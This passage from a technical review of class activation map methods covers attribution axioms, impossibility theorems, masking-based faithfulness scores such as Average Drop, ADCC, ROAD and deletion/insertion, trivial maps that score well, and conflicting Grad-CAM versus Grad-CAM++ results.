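The product $w_k^cF_k$ is what channel $k$ adds to the logit, and Grad-CAM++ shrinks the channel's weight more when this contribution is larger. Take two 2×2 channels, written row by row as 4, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 2, 2, with class weights 2 and 1. The CAM map is 8, 0, 2, 2, and the Grad-CAM++ map is 2, 0, 0.67, 0.67, so the bottom row rises from a quarter of the map's maximum to a third. Grad-CAM++ also drops channels that count against the class.

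### What axioms are good for

Violating an axiom can disqualify a map, however convincing it looks. EigenCAM doesn't use the class score, so it can't give zero to every position that the head doesn't use. We can therefore reject it as an explanation of the score without running the blind-zone experiment. Sarpong and Commey add that a proof about a method holds across benchmarks, whereas experiments on the same benchmarks have led to incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful.

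With a linear head, the raw map also gives an exact prediction that anyone can check. If one deletes a set $T$ of positions, the logit falls by

$$\frac1Z\sum_{(x,y)\in T}M_c(x,y).$$

In an earlier example, the four contributions were 2, 0, −0.5 and −0.5, and the logit was 1. Deleting the bottom row raises the logit to 2. Deleting the top left position and one bottom position lowers it to −0.5. The contributions predict the effect of deleting any combination of positions, but only because the head adds them up. For $f=x_1x_2$ at (1, 1), deleting either feature lowers the output by 1, and so does deleting both, so no pair of numbers could predict all three results by addition.

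Satisfying several axioms can also prove very little. Consider a method that gives each of $n$ features the same share,

$$a_i=\frac{f(x)-f(x')}{n}.$$

The result is a uniformly grey picture. It is complete, symmetric and linear in $f$, and it depends only on the function the network computes. It also satisfies sensitivity as Sundararajan and colleagues first state it, because a single changed feature that alters the output gets a non-zero value. The picture satisfies these axioms even when they are applied to pixels and the whole network, where every method in the table fails. It violates only the dummy axiom.

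Completeness in particular does little to constrain the value at any one position. Sarpong and Commey point out that it implies the non-zero rule only when the input and the baseline differ in a single feature. Otherwise it guarantees only that at least one feature has a non-zero value. The feature maps of a photograph differ from empty ones at many positions, so a map that satisfies completeness can still put its values in the wrong places, as XGrad-CAM does without pooling.

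### Contribution or slope

Some desirable properties are also incompatible. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove this for completeness and a property they call weak dependence. A ReLU network divides the input space into regions, and within region $i$ it computes a linear function, $f(x)=w_i\cdot x+b_i$. A map has weak dependence if it depends only on $w_i$ and $b_i$, and is therefore the same for every input in the region. The plain gradient has this property because it equals $w_i$ throughout the region.

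Under the usual definition of completeness, the conflict is obvious. The attributions must add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, which changes as $x$ moves through a region, while a weakly dependent map stays the same. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore prove their result for a looser definition. They call a map $S(x)$ complete if some fixed rule $\phi$ recovers the output from the map and the input together:

$$\phi(S(x),x)=f(x).$$

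In a network without biases, the gradient passes this test, since multiplying it by the input gives the output.

This fails when the model has biases. With $D$ input features, each region has $D$ weights and one bias, but the map has only $D$ numbers. Two different linear functions must therefore share a map, and no rule can recover both outputs from that map throughout the region. (This assumes that the map varies continuously with the weights and the bias. Otherwise, one could encode two numbers in one by interleaving their digits.) A baseline helps only in special cases, such as when it lies in the same region as the input.

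Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate the conflict with Integrated Gradients and the function

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\begin{cases}x_1+3x_2 & \text{if } x_1,x_2\le 1\\ 3x_1+x_2 & \text{if } x_1,x_2>1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With the baseline (0, 0), $x_1$ and $x_2$ receive attributions of 2.5 and 3.5 at the point (1.5, 1.5), 4 and 4 at (2, 2), and 10 and 6 at (4, 4). The order of the attributions reverses, even though the output is three times as sensitive to $x_1$ as to $x_2$ at all three points. Srinivas and Fleuret find this counter-intuitive, but it is puzzling only if one takes a feature's contribution to be the slope of the output with respect to that feature.

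The same choice arises with class activation maps. In the one-channel example with the feature map 3, 1, 2, 0 and the head weights 2, 2, 0, 0, HiResCAM correctly gives the top row 6 and 2, the amounts those positions added to the logit. The gradient there is 2 and 2, which is also correct but measures how fast the logit would rise if the activations rose slightly.

A map over positions has even fewer values than a map over inputs. The last layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels but only 49 positions, so 49 numbers would have to represent 2,048 class weights. Even without a bias, no such map could both be complete in the looser sense and depend only on the weights.

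Srinivas and Fleuret replace the single map with separate scores for the inputs and for every bias. They split the output of a ReLU network into gradient times input and a remainder from the biases, as in the derivation of XGrad-CAM. Together, the scores have both properties. To draw a picture, however, they take absolute values, rescale and enlarge the maps, and add them up, and they acknowledge that the picture has the same limits as any other saliency map. The best processing depended on the task. Keeping the signs helped to find the pixels whose removal turns a handwritten 8 into a 3, but it gave worse results in their main masking tests.

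### One attribution, opposite behaviour

People often use an attribution to guess what would happen if a feature changed. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask whether this is justified. In their set-up, someone sees the attribution at an input $x$ and must choose between two hypotheses about feature $j$, for example that the output rises or that it falls as $x_j$ increases within a distance $\delta$.

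Three functions of a single feature show the problem. The baseline is 0 and the input is 2.

| Below 1 | From 1 upwards | Behaviour near 2 | Output at 0 | Output at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1$ | $x$ | rises | 1 | 2 |
| $1+2x$ | $4-x$ | falls | 1 | 2 |
| $1+x$ | $2$ | flat | 1 | 2 |

Completeness forces the attribution to be 1 in all three cases. A feature with a positive attribution can therefore raise the output, lower it or have no effect on it near the input.

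The theorem generalises this to methods that are complete and linear, which include Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Linear means here that if $f(x)=\sum_jf_j(x_j)$, feature $j$ gets the attribution it would get for $f_j$ alone. For any rule that decides between the hypotheses from the attribution,

$$\text{true-negative rate}\;\le\;1-\text{true-positive rate},$$

where each rate is the worst over all models that fit the hypothesis in question. A coin toss that ignores the attribution already achieves equality.

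The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline gives some weight to values outside the neighbourhood of interest.
- The class of possible models includes every function that behaves in the chosen way near $x_j$ and consists of two linear pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such functions if the chosen behaviour is itself piecewise linear.

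The proof fixes the behaviour near the input and bends the function elsewhere until the attribution takes any desired value.

This is a worst-case result, and trained networks might behave better than the counterexamples. Bilodeau and colleagues also report that for the functions $ax^n-x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution and a suitable baseline, a complete and linear attribution at $x=1$ has the opposite sign to the slope between 25% and 50% of the time.

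They also trained ten networks on each of several datasets, three of them image collections (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). They varied single features by up to 10% of their range and tested whether attributions predicted the direction or the size of the effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all experiments. On images, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model around the input, were also close to random guessing. The theorem does not cover those three methods, so completeness can't be the whole explanation. Predicting the effect of one pixel may be hard.

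The theorem does not rule out using attributions to predict the effect of deleting a feature, meaning setting it to its baseline value, because the neighbourhood must exclude at least part of the baseline. For each of the three functions in the table, setting the feature to 0 lowers the output by exactly 1, which is the value of the attribution. When a model has only one feature, a complete attribution always equals the drop in output from deleting it. This is not guaranteed when features interact, as $x_1x_2$ shows.

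### Which class activation maps the theorem covers

For a map over positions, the relevant model is the head. If the head is one linear layer, the class of possible models contains only linear functions, so the second assumption fails. Bilodeau and colleagues name linear models as an exception that most methods explain correctly. The raw CAM map and HiResCAM explain this linear head correctly, within limits. Multiplying all activations at a position by a factor $s$ changes the logit by $s-1$ times the map's value there. But the map doesn't show the effect of changing only one channel.

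VGG-16 has several dense layers in its head, and such heads can form a rich class. Grad-CAM, XGrad-CAM and HiResCAM are not complete for them, so they also fall outside the theorem, though for a less reassuring reason. HiResCAM still has a precise meaning wherever the gradient exists. Its value at a position is the rate at which the logit changes when one scales all activations there:

$$\left.\frac{d}{ds}\,S_c\right|_{s=1}=\sum_k\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_k(x,y)}A_k(x,y).$$

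This is reliable for tiny changes, in line with a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that plain gradients can detect whether the output responds to a small enough change in a feature. That reliability doesn't extend to deleting the feature.

The channel weights of SHAP-CAM fall under the theorem when the head is rich, because Shapley values are complete and linear. The same counterexamples apply to LIFT-CAM's weights, which Jung and Oh showed to be complete. If only one channel feeds the head, completeness alone determines that channel's weight, which would be 1 for all three functions above. A positive weight therefore doesn't show that strengthening a channel would raise the logit.

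Clipping and rescaling break completeness, so the theorem no longer applies to the map, but they can't add information that the raw map lacked. The theorem doesn't apply to enlarged maps either, because none of them is complete for pixels. Falling outside the theorem doesn't count in a map's favour in either case.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that attribution to single features fails even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It also gives a positive result for attribution to groups. For $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1), one could give the pair a joint value of 1 instead of dividing it between the two features. A position in a class activation map is already a group, since it collects the activations of all channels. But an object usually covers several positions, and with a nonlinear head their joint effect may not equal the sum of their values.

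Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly by running it on changed inputs. For pixels, this can take many runs. In their example, finding out whether a 5% change in ten pixels can move the output by more than 1% takes about 20,000 evaluations, for a detection rate above 90%. Measuring the effect of deleting each position in a 7 × 7 grid takes only 49 runs of the head, and it doesn't require assuming that the head is linear.

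### Two formal audits from 2026

Sarpong and Commey published the most systematic comparison of attribution methods and axioms in July 2026. Their matrix lists Grad-CAM as not complete and as satisfying sensitivity and implementation invariance only under conditions, which broadly agrees with the table above. Several other entries are wrong or too generous:

- HiResCAM gets an unconditional mark for the non-zero half of sensitivity. But it can assign 0 to an activation that produced the whole score if the head is flat at that point. The matrix marks gradient times input, which is the same calculation on different features, as conditional.
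- Grad-CAM gets one for linearity, although the formula in the survey includes clipping. The clipped maps for $f$ and $-f$ show opposite halves of the raw map and don't cancel, while the map for their sum is blank.
- Score-CAM also gets one for linearity. Its softmax over channels rules this out, because doubling the score changes the ratios between the weights.
- Grad-CAM counts as continuous. This is true of the raw map with a linear head, where the gradient is constant. If the head contains ReLUs, the gradient can jump when one of them switches. The survey itself cites attacks in which tiny changes to an image alter a Grad-CAM map substantially.
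- The condition for Grad-CAM's implementation invariance is global average pooling. With or without pooling, Grad-CAM satisfies the axiom for the head but not for the whole network.

The survey also overstates a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues, which concerns what one can infer from an attribution, and only for rich classes of models. The survey describes it as proof that no method can combine linearity, completeness and a form of faithfulness, which would make disagreement among methods unavoidable. But HiResCAM has all three properties when the model has a linear head.

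The implications between axioms are more reliable. Conserving the score at every layer implies completeness, but the converse does not hold. Implementation invariance and symmetry are independent of each other. The survey ends with a checklist of what researchers should state, including which output they explain, what counts as a feature, and whether they clipped, normalised or smoothed the values. The checklist may be the most useful part of the survey for heat maps, since the answers determine which row of the table applies.

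The other audit, *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, dates from February 2026 and is about stability. It has four axioms:

- A1: a small change to the input changes the explanation only slightly.
- A2: merging two features that carry the same information leaves the explanation consistent.
- A3: the explanation changes smoothly when the model changes slightly, for instance during training.
- A4: a mild shift in the data changes the average explanation only slightly.

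According to the study's review of earlier work, gradient-based methods such as Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM++ partly satisfy A1 but break A2 and A4. The formal axioms give this blanket claim little support. A1 and A4 assume that the explanation changes at a limited rate and derive bounds from that. A3 describes the study's reliability score, $1/(1+\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the average change in the explanation. The formula satisfies A3 for any method. A heat map that never changed would score a perfect 1, although it would explain nothing. The study says that its score should complement tests of faithfulness, not replace them.

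### When an axiom for feature vectors counts against a heat map

A2 conflicts with older axioms even for ordinary lists of features. Take $f=x_1+x_2$ with $x_1=x_2=1$. Completeness and symmetry give each feature 1. The study's rule merges the two features by dropping $x_2$ and doubling $x_1$. If the output stays at 2, completeness gives the remaining feature 2, which A2 compares with the 1 that $x_1$ had before. The Shapley value fails A2 because it is complete and symmetric, so this failure is hardly a defect.

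A further problem is that an image with a pixel removed is no longer rectangular. Failing A2 as written should not count against a heat map.

The idea behind A2 does carry over to channels. If we split a channel into two identical copies and give each copy half of the class weight, the logit stays the same for every image, and the map should too. Grad-CAM passes this test because it adds the two halves back together, but Grad-CAM++ fails it. In the earlier example, Grad-CAM++ gave the channel 4, 0, 0, 0 a weight of 0.5. After the split, each copy gets a weight of 0.33, so the map changes from 2, 0, 0.67, 0.67 to 2.67, 0, 0.67, 0.67. The bottom row falls from a third of full brightness to a quarter, though the classifier's behaviour has not changed. This failure does count against Grad-CAM++, because its weights are supposed to measure how much the channels matter.

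A1 and A4 need no such translation, since they compare whole maps, and a heat map can change too much just as a list of numbers can. For axioms about individual features, the relevance of a proof depends on what someone concludes from the map. A researcher who deletes positions from the feature maps can rely on a proof about positions. A doctor who looks at a heat map over a scan draws conclusions about the scan, so the failures in the last row of the table matter to her even if the map does well on its own grid.

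## Testing maps by masking the image

Heat maps fail the formal axioms when those axioms are applied to pixels, but they could still be roughly right about which parts of an image matter. Researchers usually check this by hiding part of the image and running the network again. Hiding the regions that a faithful map highlights should lower the class score much more than hiding other regions. The test needs no human labels, but its result depends partly on how the pixels are hidden.

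Selvaraju and colleagues used an early form of this masking test in 2016. They masked patches of an image, recorded how much the class score changed, and compared the resulting occlusion map with each heat map. Over 2,510 PASCAL VOC photographs, the average rank correlation with the occlusion maps was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.208 for CAM, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. They concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful than all existing methods. But both correlations are low, and the two methods give the same picture when the network's head consists of pooling and one linear layer. CAM needed a modified network, so the figures probably compare maps of two different classifiers.

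### Keeping only what the map highlights

Chattopadhay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, introduced two scores that are still in wide use. They enlarge the map to the size of the image, multiply the image by it pixel by pixel, and give the result to the network. Let $Y_i$ be the probability of the class for the full image $i$, and $O_i$ the probability for the masked image. Over $N$ images,

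$$\text{Average Drop}=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\max(0,\,Y_i-O_i)}{Y_i},$$

and Increase in Confidence is the percentage of images for which $O_i>Y_i$.

Suppose the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.8 for a photograph and 0.4 for the masked version. The drop is (0.8 − 0.4)/0.8, or 50%. If the masked version scored 0.9 instead, the drop would be 0 and the image would count towards Increase in Confidence. This test keeps the highlighted region and hides the rest, so a low Average Drop is good.

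Domeniconi and colleagues print the formula with $O_i$ in the denominator. The same photograph would then have a drop of 100%, and a fall from 0.8 to 0.1 would be a drop of 700%. This is probably a misprint, because the composite scores that use Average Drop require it to be between 0 and 1.

One such composite is ADCC, from Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*. It adds two requirements to a low Average Drop:

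- Complexity is the average value of the map over all pixels, and should be low.
- Coherency is the correlation between the map and a second map that the same method makes for the masked image. It should be high, and Poppi and colleagues rescale it to run from 0 to 1.

With all three as fractions, ADCC is their harmonic mean:

$$\text{ADCC}=3\left(\frac{1}{\text{Coherency}}+\frac{1}{1-\text{Complexity}}+\frac{1}{1-\text{Average Drop}}\right)^{-1}.$$

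If the dog's map has a Coherency of 0.9 and a Complexity of 0.3, its ADCC is 0.66. ADCC is a harmonic mean, which stays close to its smallest term, so good results on the other terms can't make up for a very bad one.

### Removing pixels step by step

*RISE* (2018) proposed deletion and insertion, which use only the order in which a map ranks the pixels. Deletion removes the highest-ranked pixels first and records the class probability after each step. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first. With $x_{-s}$ for the image after $s$ steps of deletion and $x_{+s}$ for the image after $s$ steps of insertion,

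$$\text{Deletion}=\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}f_c(x_{-s}),\qquad \text{Insertion}=\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}f_c(x_{+s}).$$

The deletion and insertion scores are the areas under the two probability curves, so a faithful map should have a low deletion score and a high insertion score. Suppose only one of an image's four patches matters, and removing it lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.1. The deletion score is 0.1 if the map ranks that patch first, and (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.1)/4, or about 0.63, if the map ranks it last.

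The details vary between studies. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) uses the official *RISE* code, which removes 1% of the pixels per step, or 502 pixels of a 224 × 224 image. According to *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023), most studies continue until no pixels remain, but some stop after the first 3.6%, 30% or 50%.

ROAD, short for Remove and Debias, comes from Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. It removes pixels in two orders, most relevant first (MoRF) and least relevant first (LeRF), and fills the gaps with values estimated from the surrounding pixels. Rong and colleagues measured accuracy over a whole dataset. Domeniconi and colleagues use a version for single images:

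$$\text{ROAD}=\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k\in K}\bigl[f_c(x_{\text{LeRF},k})-f_c(x_{\text{MoRF},k})\bigr],\qquad K=\{0.2,\,0.4,\,0.6,\,0.8\},$$

where $k$ is the fraction of pixels removed. A high score means that the network tolerates the loss of the pixels the map ranks low but not of those it ranks high.

Domeniconi and colleagues propose ARCC, which replaces the $1-\text{Average Drop}$ term in ADCC with ROAD. If the dog's map had a ROAD score of 0.2, its ARCC would be 0.40. The formula makes sense only when ROAD is positive, but a map that ranks the pixels backwards gets a negative ROAD score.

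### A useless map with nearly perfect scores

Masking an image with a map that is 1 everywhere leaves the image unchanged, so the map's Average Drop is exactly 0. Poppi and colleagues used this in 2021 to design Fake-CAM, a map that is 1 everywhere except in the top left corner, where it is 0. They compared it with real CAM methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and six networks. The table gives their results for two of the networks, in percent.

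| Network | Method | Average Drop | Increase in Confidence | Deletion | Insertion | Complexity | ADCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Fake-CAM | 0.15 | 45.51 | 32.87 | 35.70 | 100.00 | 0.01 |
| VGG-16 | Grad-CAM | 66.42 | 5.92 | 11.12 | 19.56 | 15.65 | 53.52 |
| VGG-16 | Grad-CAM++ | 32.88 | 20.10 | 8.82 | 36.60 | 26.33 | 75.65 |
| VGG-16 | Score-CAM | 26.13 | 24.75 | 9.52 | 47.00 | 20.27 | 81.66 |
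| ResNet-50 | Fake-CAM | 0.38 | 47.54 | 38.06 | 38.72 | 100.00 | 0.01 |
| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 32.99 | 24.27 | 17.49 | 48.48 | 22.24 | 75.27 |
| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM++ | 12.82 | 40.63 | 14.10 | 53.51 | 43.99 | 75.86 |
| ResNet-50 | Score-CAM | 8.61 | 46.00 | 13.33 | 54.16 | 42.05 | 78.14 |

Fake-CAM has the best Average Drop and the best Increase in Confidence on both networks. It scores about 45% on Increase in Confidence because it barely changes the image. Such a small change raises the probability about as often as it lowers it, which gives a score near 50%.

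On VGG-16, Fake-CAM also beats Grad-CAM at insertion, although nearly all its pixels are tied and the software's tie-breaking rule determines their order. It scores poorly on deletion, as it should, and near zero on ADCC because its Complexity is close to 1.

Among the real methods, Score-CAM had the lowest Average Drop on all six networks. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Score-CAM gets its channel weights from much the same test. Opti-CAM goes further and optimises its weights for the score of the masked image, yet it did worse than Grad-CAM in the blind-zone experiment, so a method can do well on the masked image without showing what the network used.

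The same concern applies to deletion and insertion. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) presents a method that directly optimises the areas under the deletion and insertion curves. A good score for such a map shows that the optimisation worked, but checking whether the map is faithful requires a different test.

### A grey map that passes the composite test

In May 2026, Domeniconi and colleagues tested three trivial maps on 1,000 ImageNet images and four networks (ResNet18, VGG11, Swin-Tiny and ConvNeXt-Tiny). One had random values between 0 and 1, and another was 1 everywhere except one pixel. The third, HalfCAM, was 0.5 everywhere except one pixel at 0 and one at 1. HalfCAM scored about as well as real CAM methods on both Average Drop and ADCC.

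The formula for ADCC shows why. Multiplying an image by 0.5 dims it but leaves every object visible. If the probability stays the same, the Average Drop is 0. Complexity is 0.5, and Coherency is 1 because the method produces the same map for every image. Then

$$\text{ADCC}=\frac{3}{1+2+1}=0.75 .$$

Even with an Average Drop of 10%, a plain grey map would score 0.73. That is within the range of 0.70 to 0.79 that Poppi and colleagues found for the real methods they tested on their ResNets and ResNeXts. A darker grey could score higher, as long as the network still recognised the dimmed image.

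All three trivial maps scored low on ROAD and ARCC. HalfCAM ranks only two pixels and leaves the others tied, so removing its "most relevant" pixels harms the prediction about as much as removing its "least relevant" ones. The difference between the two orders is close to zero, which also lowers ARCC.

### The hole is also a signal

When masking part of an image lowers the class score, the cause may be the lost evidence or the classifier's unfamiliarity with masked images. An earlier test called ROAR (Remove and Retrain) made such images familiar by retraining the classifier on them. But ROAR requires training a new network for each method and each amount of masking, and Rong and colleagues showed that it introduces another error.

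Suppose the task is to say whether an object is in the left or the right half of an image. A good map highlights the object, so the test removes pixels on the side where the object was. A retrained classifier can infer the side from the position of the missing pixels. Its accuracy therefore stays high, which gives the map a bad score.

Rong and colleagues express this in terms of mutual information $I$, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. With $C$ for the class, $M$ for the mask and $x'$ for the image after removal,

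$$I(x';C)=I(C;x'\mid M)+I(C;M)-I(C;M\mid x').$$

The left side is the information the altered image contains about the class, and it determines the result of the test. The first term on the right is the information from the remaining pixel values, which the test should measure. The second is the information in the shape of the mask. The third is the information the mask would add for someone who already has the altered image. If all removed pixels have the same grey value, the mask is plainly visible, so the third term is zero and nothing offsets the second.

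On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the masks alone, without any pixel values. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

To make the hole hard to see, they replace each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weight 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. When neighbouring pixels are missing too, this gives a system of linear equations, which a computer can solve quickly. They then add a little noise so that a network can't detect the regularity.

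The new filling made the rankings much more consistent. With a fixed fill colour, the rankings of eight attribution methods under the two removal orders were almost uncorrelated (0.01 without retraining and −0.01 with it), and one method ranked best in one order and worst in the other. With the new filling, the correlations rose to 0.58 and 0.61. Retraining also changed the rankings very little, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 between rankings with and without it, so Rong and colleagues dropped it and saved 99% of the computing time.

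The eight methods were variants of Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, which work on single pixels. Rong and colleagues also used randomly scattered pixels when they tested how easily a network can detect the filled-in ones. Masking with a class activation map removes large connected regions. Filling a wide gap by averaging neighbours produces a smooth patch with no texture, which should be easier to detect. ROAD may therefore leave more detectable traces when it is used to test CAM methods than these results suggest.

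*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion to insertion because deletion starts from the real photograph, whereas its version of insertion starts from a black image. This argument is good only for the first steps, since both curves also include images with most of their pixels missing. Insertion also tends to give better scores to spread-out maps, which bring in useful context early, while deletion tends to give better scores to sharp ones.

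Researchers make many choices that affect the result of a masking test. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, lists the size of the removed pieces, what replaces them, and whether the test tracks the probability of the predicted class or the correct one. Akter et al. (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, add the order of removal and treat the resulting scores as complementary evidence, not a definitive measure of quality.

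The step size can determine the result in very large images. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* describes images whose evidence covers less than 0.01% of the area. The first 1% step removes all of it, so the curve can't show whether the map ranked the evidence first. The study therefore also computes deletion on a logarithmic scale, which makes the early steps much smaller.

### Six shapes on crowded backgrounds

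Finding out which score to trust requires images for which the right map is known. Domeniconi and colleagues built such a set by placing shapes on scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. The six classes were circles, squares and triangles, each filled or empty, with random colours, sizes, angles and positions. All six classes had the same mix of backgrounds, so the four networks could have reached their accuracy of about 99% only by using the shapes.

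They made maps with five CAM methods and five other attribution methods, and measured how closely each map matched the true location of the shape. They then checked how well each evaluation score agreed with this measurement. ARCC agreed best and Average Drop worst. Average Drop also came last on FunnyBirds, an artificial dataset of birds with removable parts, where ARCC and ROAD did about equally well.

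This is the most direct evidence that Average Drop measures faithfulness poorly, and it agrees with the results for the trivial maps. The evidence for ARCC is weaker because many of the shapes are small, which gives an advantage to a score that rewards small highlighted areas. Domeniconi and colleagues also took all CAM maps from the end of each network's shallowest stage, so the ranking of the scores may not hold for the last-layer maps that most people use.

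The true map is also not quite as certain as it seems. A network may recognise a triangle from one corner, and a map that highlighted only that corner would be faithful to the network but match the whole shape badly. A network may also need to use the background pixels inside a circle's outline to tell whether the circle is empty or filled, so those pixels can predict the class even though the background as a whole does not.

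### Order without magnitude

ROAD, deletion and insertion use only the order of a map's values. For example, HiResCAM's map 6, 2, 0, 0 from the one-channel example adds up to the logit of 8. A map of 6, 5, 0, 0 adds up to 11, but it ranks the positions the same way and so gets the same score. These tests therefore don't measure whether a map is complete, or whether a region at half brightness contributed half as much as the brightest one.

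Domeniconi and colleagues illustrate this by raising every value of a Grad-CAM++ map to the power of 1/8. A value of 0.1 becomes 0.75, so faint regions become bright and the map looks completely different. ROAD stayed at 0.71, while ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63.

ARCC at least responds to such a change, but it doesn't measure whether the values are right. Its Complexity term scores darker maps higher regardless of what the network did. If the evidence is spread over the whole image, a faithful map has a high Complexity and scores lower as a result.

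### Grad-CAM++ wins, ties and loses

If these scores measured a stable property of the methods, different studies should rank the same two methods in the same order. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ are the best test because so many studies compare them. In 2017, Chattopadhay and colleagues found a lower Average Drop for Grad-CAM++ on both ImageNet and PASCAL VOC. But the two scores gave different rankings on PASCAL VOC, where Grad-CAM had the better Increase in Confidence, at 21.43% compared with 18.96%. Poppi and colleagues later found a lower Average Drop for Grad-CAM++ on all six of their networks.

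Other groups got different results. In *Cluster-CAM* (2023), the two methods were almost tied. Two applied studies from 2026, each using 200 test images and a small network trained from scratch, found a clear advantage for Grad-CAM. Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah classified plant diseases in *AgroVisNet*, and Ahmed and Syfullah classified hand signs in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*.

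| Study | Images and network | Average Drop, Grad-CAM | Average Drop, Grad-CAM++ | Broader map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chattopadhay and colleagues | ImageNet, VGG-16 | 46.56% | 36.84% | Grad-CAM++ |
| Chattopadhay and colleagues | PASCAL VOC, VGG-16 | 28.54% | 19.53% | Grad-CAM++ |
| Poppi and colleagues | ImageNet, VGG-16 | 66.42% | 32.88% | Grad-CAM++ |
| Poppi and colleagues | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 32.99% | 12.82% | Grad-CAM++ |
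| *Cluster-CAM* | natural images | 17.94% | 18.44% | not reported |
| Mandal and colleagues | plant diseases, own network | 41.5% | 61.6% | Grad-CAM |
| Ahmed and Syfullah | sign language, own network | 53.71% | 97.40% | Grad-CAM |

Even the figures for the same method on the same kind of network differ a lot. Grad-CAM's Average Drop for VGG-16 on ImageNet was 46.56% in one study and 66.42% in another.

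The last column suggests that the breadth of the maps explains the reversals. Wherever the studies describe the maps, the method with the broader map has the lower Average Drop. A broader map hides less of the image, so the network has more information to use. In the study by Poppi and colleagues, the Grad-CAM++ maps had between 1.7 and 2 times the Complexity of the Grad-CAM maps on every network. Ahmed and Syfullah likewise attribute the collapse of Grad-CAM++ on sign language to its compact maps, which hide parts of the hand that the network needs.

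In an ordinary ReLU network, Grad-CAM++ maps are broad because the method discards negative gradients, so no channel can cancel another. *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (2022) tested a version of Grad-CAM that also discards them, using a relative score similar to Average Drop. This version beat ordinary Grad-CAM by factors of 1.16 and 1.25, while Grad-CAM++ did so by 1.24 and 1.27. Most of Grad-CAM++'s advantage therefore comes from discarding negative gradients rather than from its elaborate weighting.

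It is less clear why the maps in the two applied studies were compact, but the activation function is one possible cause. Both networks use Swish, a smooth alternative to ReLU that gives slightly negative outputs for negative inputs. The shortcut in Grad-CAM++ assumes ReLU or linear layers, and it divides each positive gradient $g$ in a channel by $2+g\sum_{x,y}A_k(x,y)$. With ReLU, this divisor is at least 2. With Swish, the sum can be negative, so the divisor can be close to zero or negative. For example, it is 0.1 if $g$ times the sum is −1.9, and −0.1 if that product is −2.1. A few channels could then outweigh all the others or count with the wrong sign, which might well leave a small bright spot. Neither study tested this, but repeating the comparison with ReLU in place of Swish would show whether it is the cause.

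Breadth can't fully explain the results, because deletion and insertion don't depend on how bright a map is. Grad-CAM also did better on these scores for sign language, with 0.081 against 0.110 for deletion and 0.888 against 0.774 for insertion. In the comparison by Poppi and colleagues, Grad-CAM++ did better on both scores for all six networks. The quality of the methods' pixel rankings must therefore also vary between networks or datasets.

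The two applied studies should not count as independent confirmation of each other. They share two authors, a similar network design and the same evaluation procedure, so an unusual feature of the design or an error in the code could affect both. They show that Grad-CAM++ does not always outperform Grad-CAM, but not that Grad-CAM is generally better.

Faithfulness scores often disagree in this way. Sarpong and Commey cite Tomsett and colleagues, who found that several popular scores correlate only weakly and that the method ranked highest by one score is often ranked lowest by another. They recommend using several scores and reporting where the scores disagree.

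### When random deletion does more damage

A comparison with random deletion should show whether a map contains any useful information. On sign language, random deletion scored 0.211, much worse than either map. On plant diseases, however, removing pixels at random lowered the probability faster than removing them in the order given by either map, with a deletion score of 0.225 compared with 0.340 and 0.356. Mandal and colleagues explain that the leaf fills most of the frame and shows signs of disease in many places, so the network can still recognise the disease after losing one compact region.

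Random deletion also scatters holes over the entire leaf and disturbs the texture everywhere, while masking guided by a class activation map removes one smooth patch and leaves the rest intact. A fairer control would remove a region of the same size and shape from elsewhere in the image.

The same problem appears in *endoExplain* (2026), an audit of classifiers for colonoscopy images. For 172 images with high scores, deleting the regions highlighted by the five CAM methods lowered the logit by an average of 0.518 to 1.687, depending on the method, but random deletion lowered it by 1.906. Over all 1,000 images, HiResCAM was the only CAM method whose deletions lowered the logit on average, by 0.321, while random deletion lowered it by 0.562. Eigen-CAM, which doesn't use the class score, overlapped best with the lesions that doctors look for, yet deleting the regions it highlighted raised the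 logit by 0.192.

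## Testing maps on randomised models and known cues

A low score in a masking test may result from a poor map or from how the network reacts to a damaged image. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by leaving the image intact and changing the network or the class. They can also build images in which they know where the evidence is.

### Random weights

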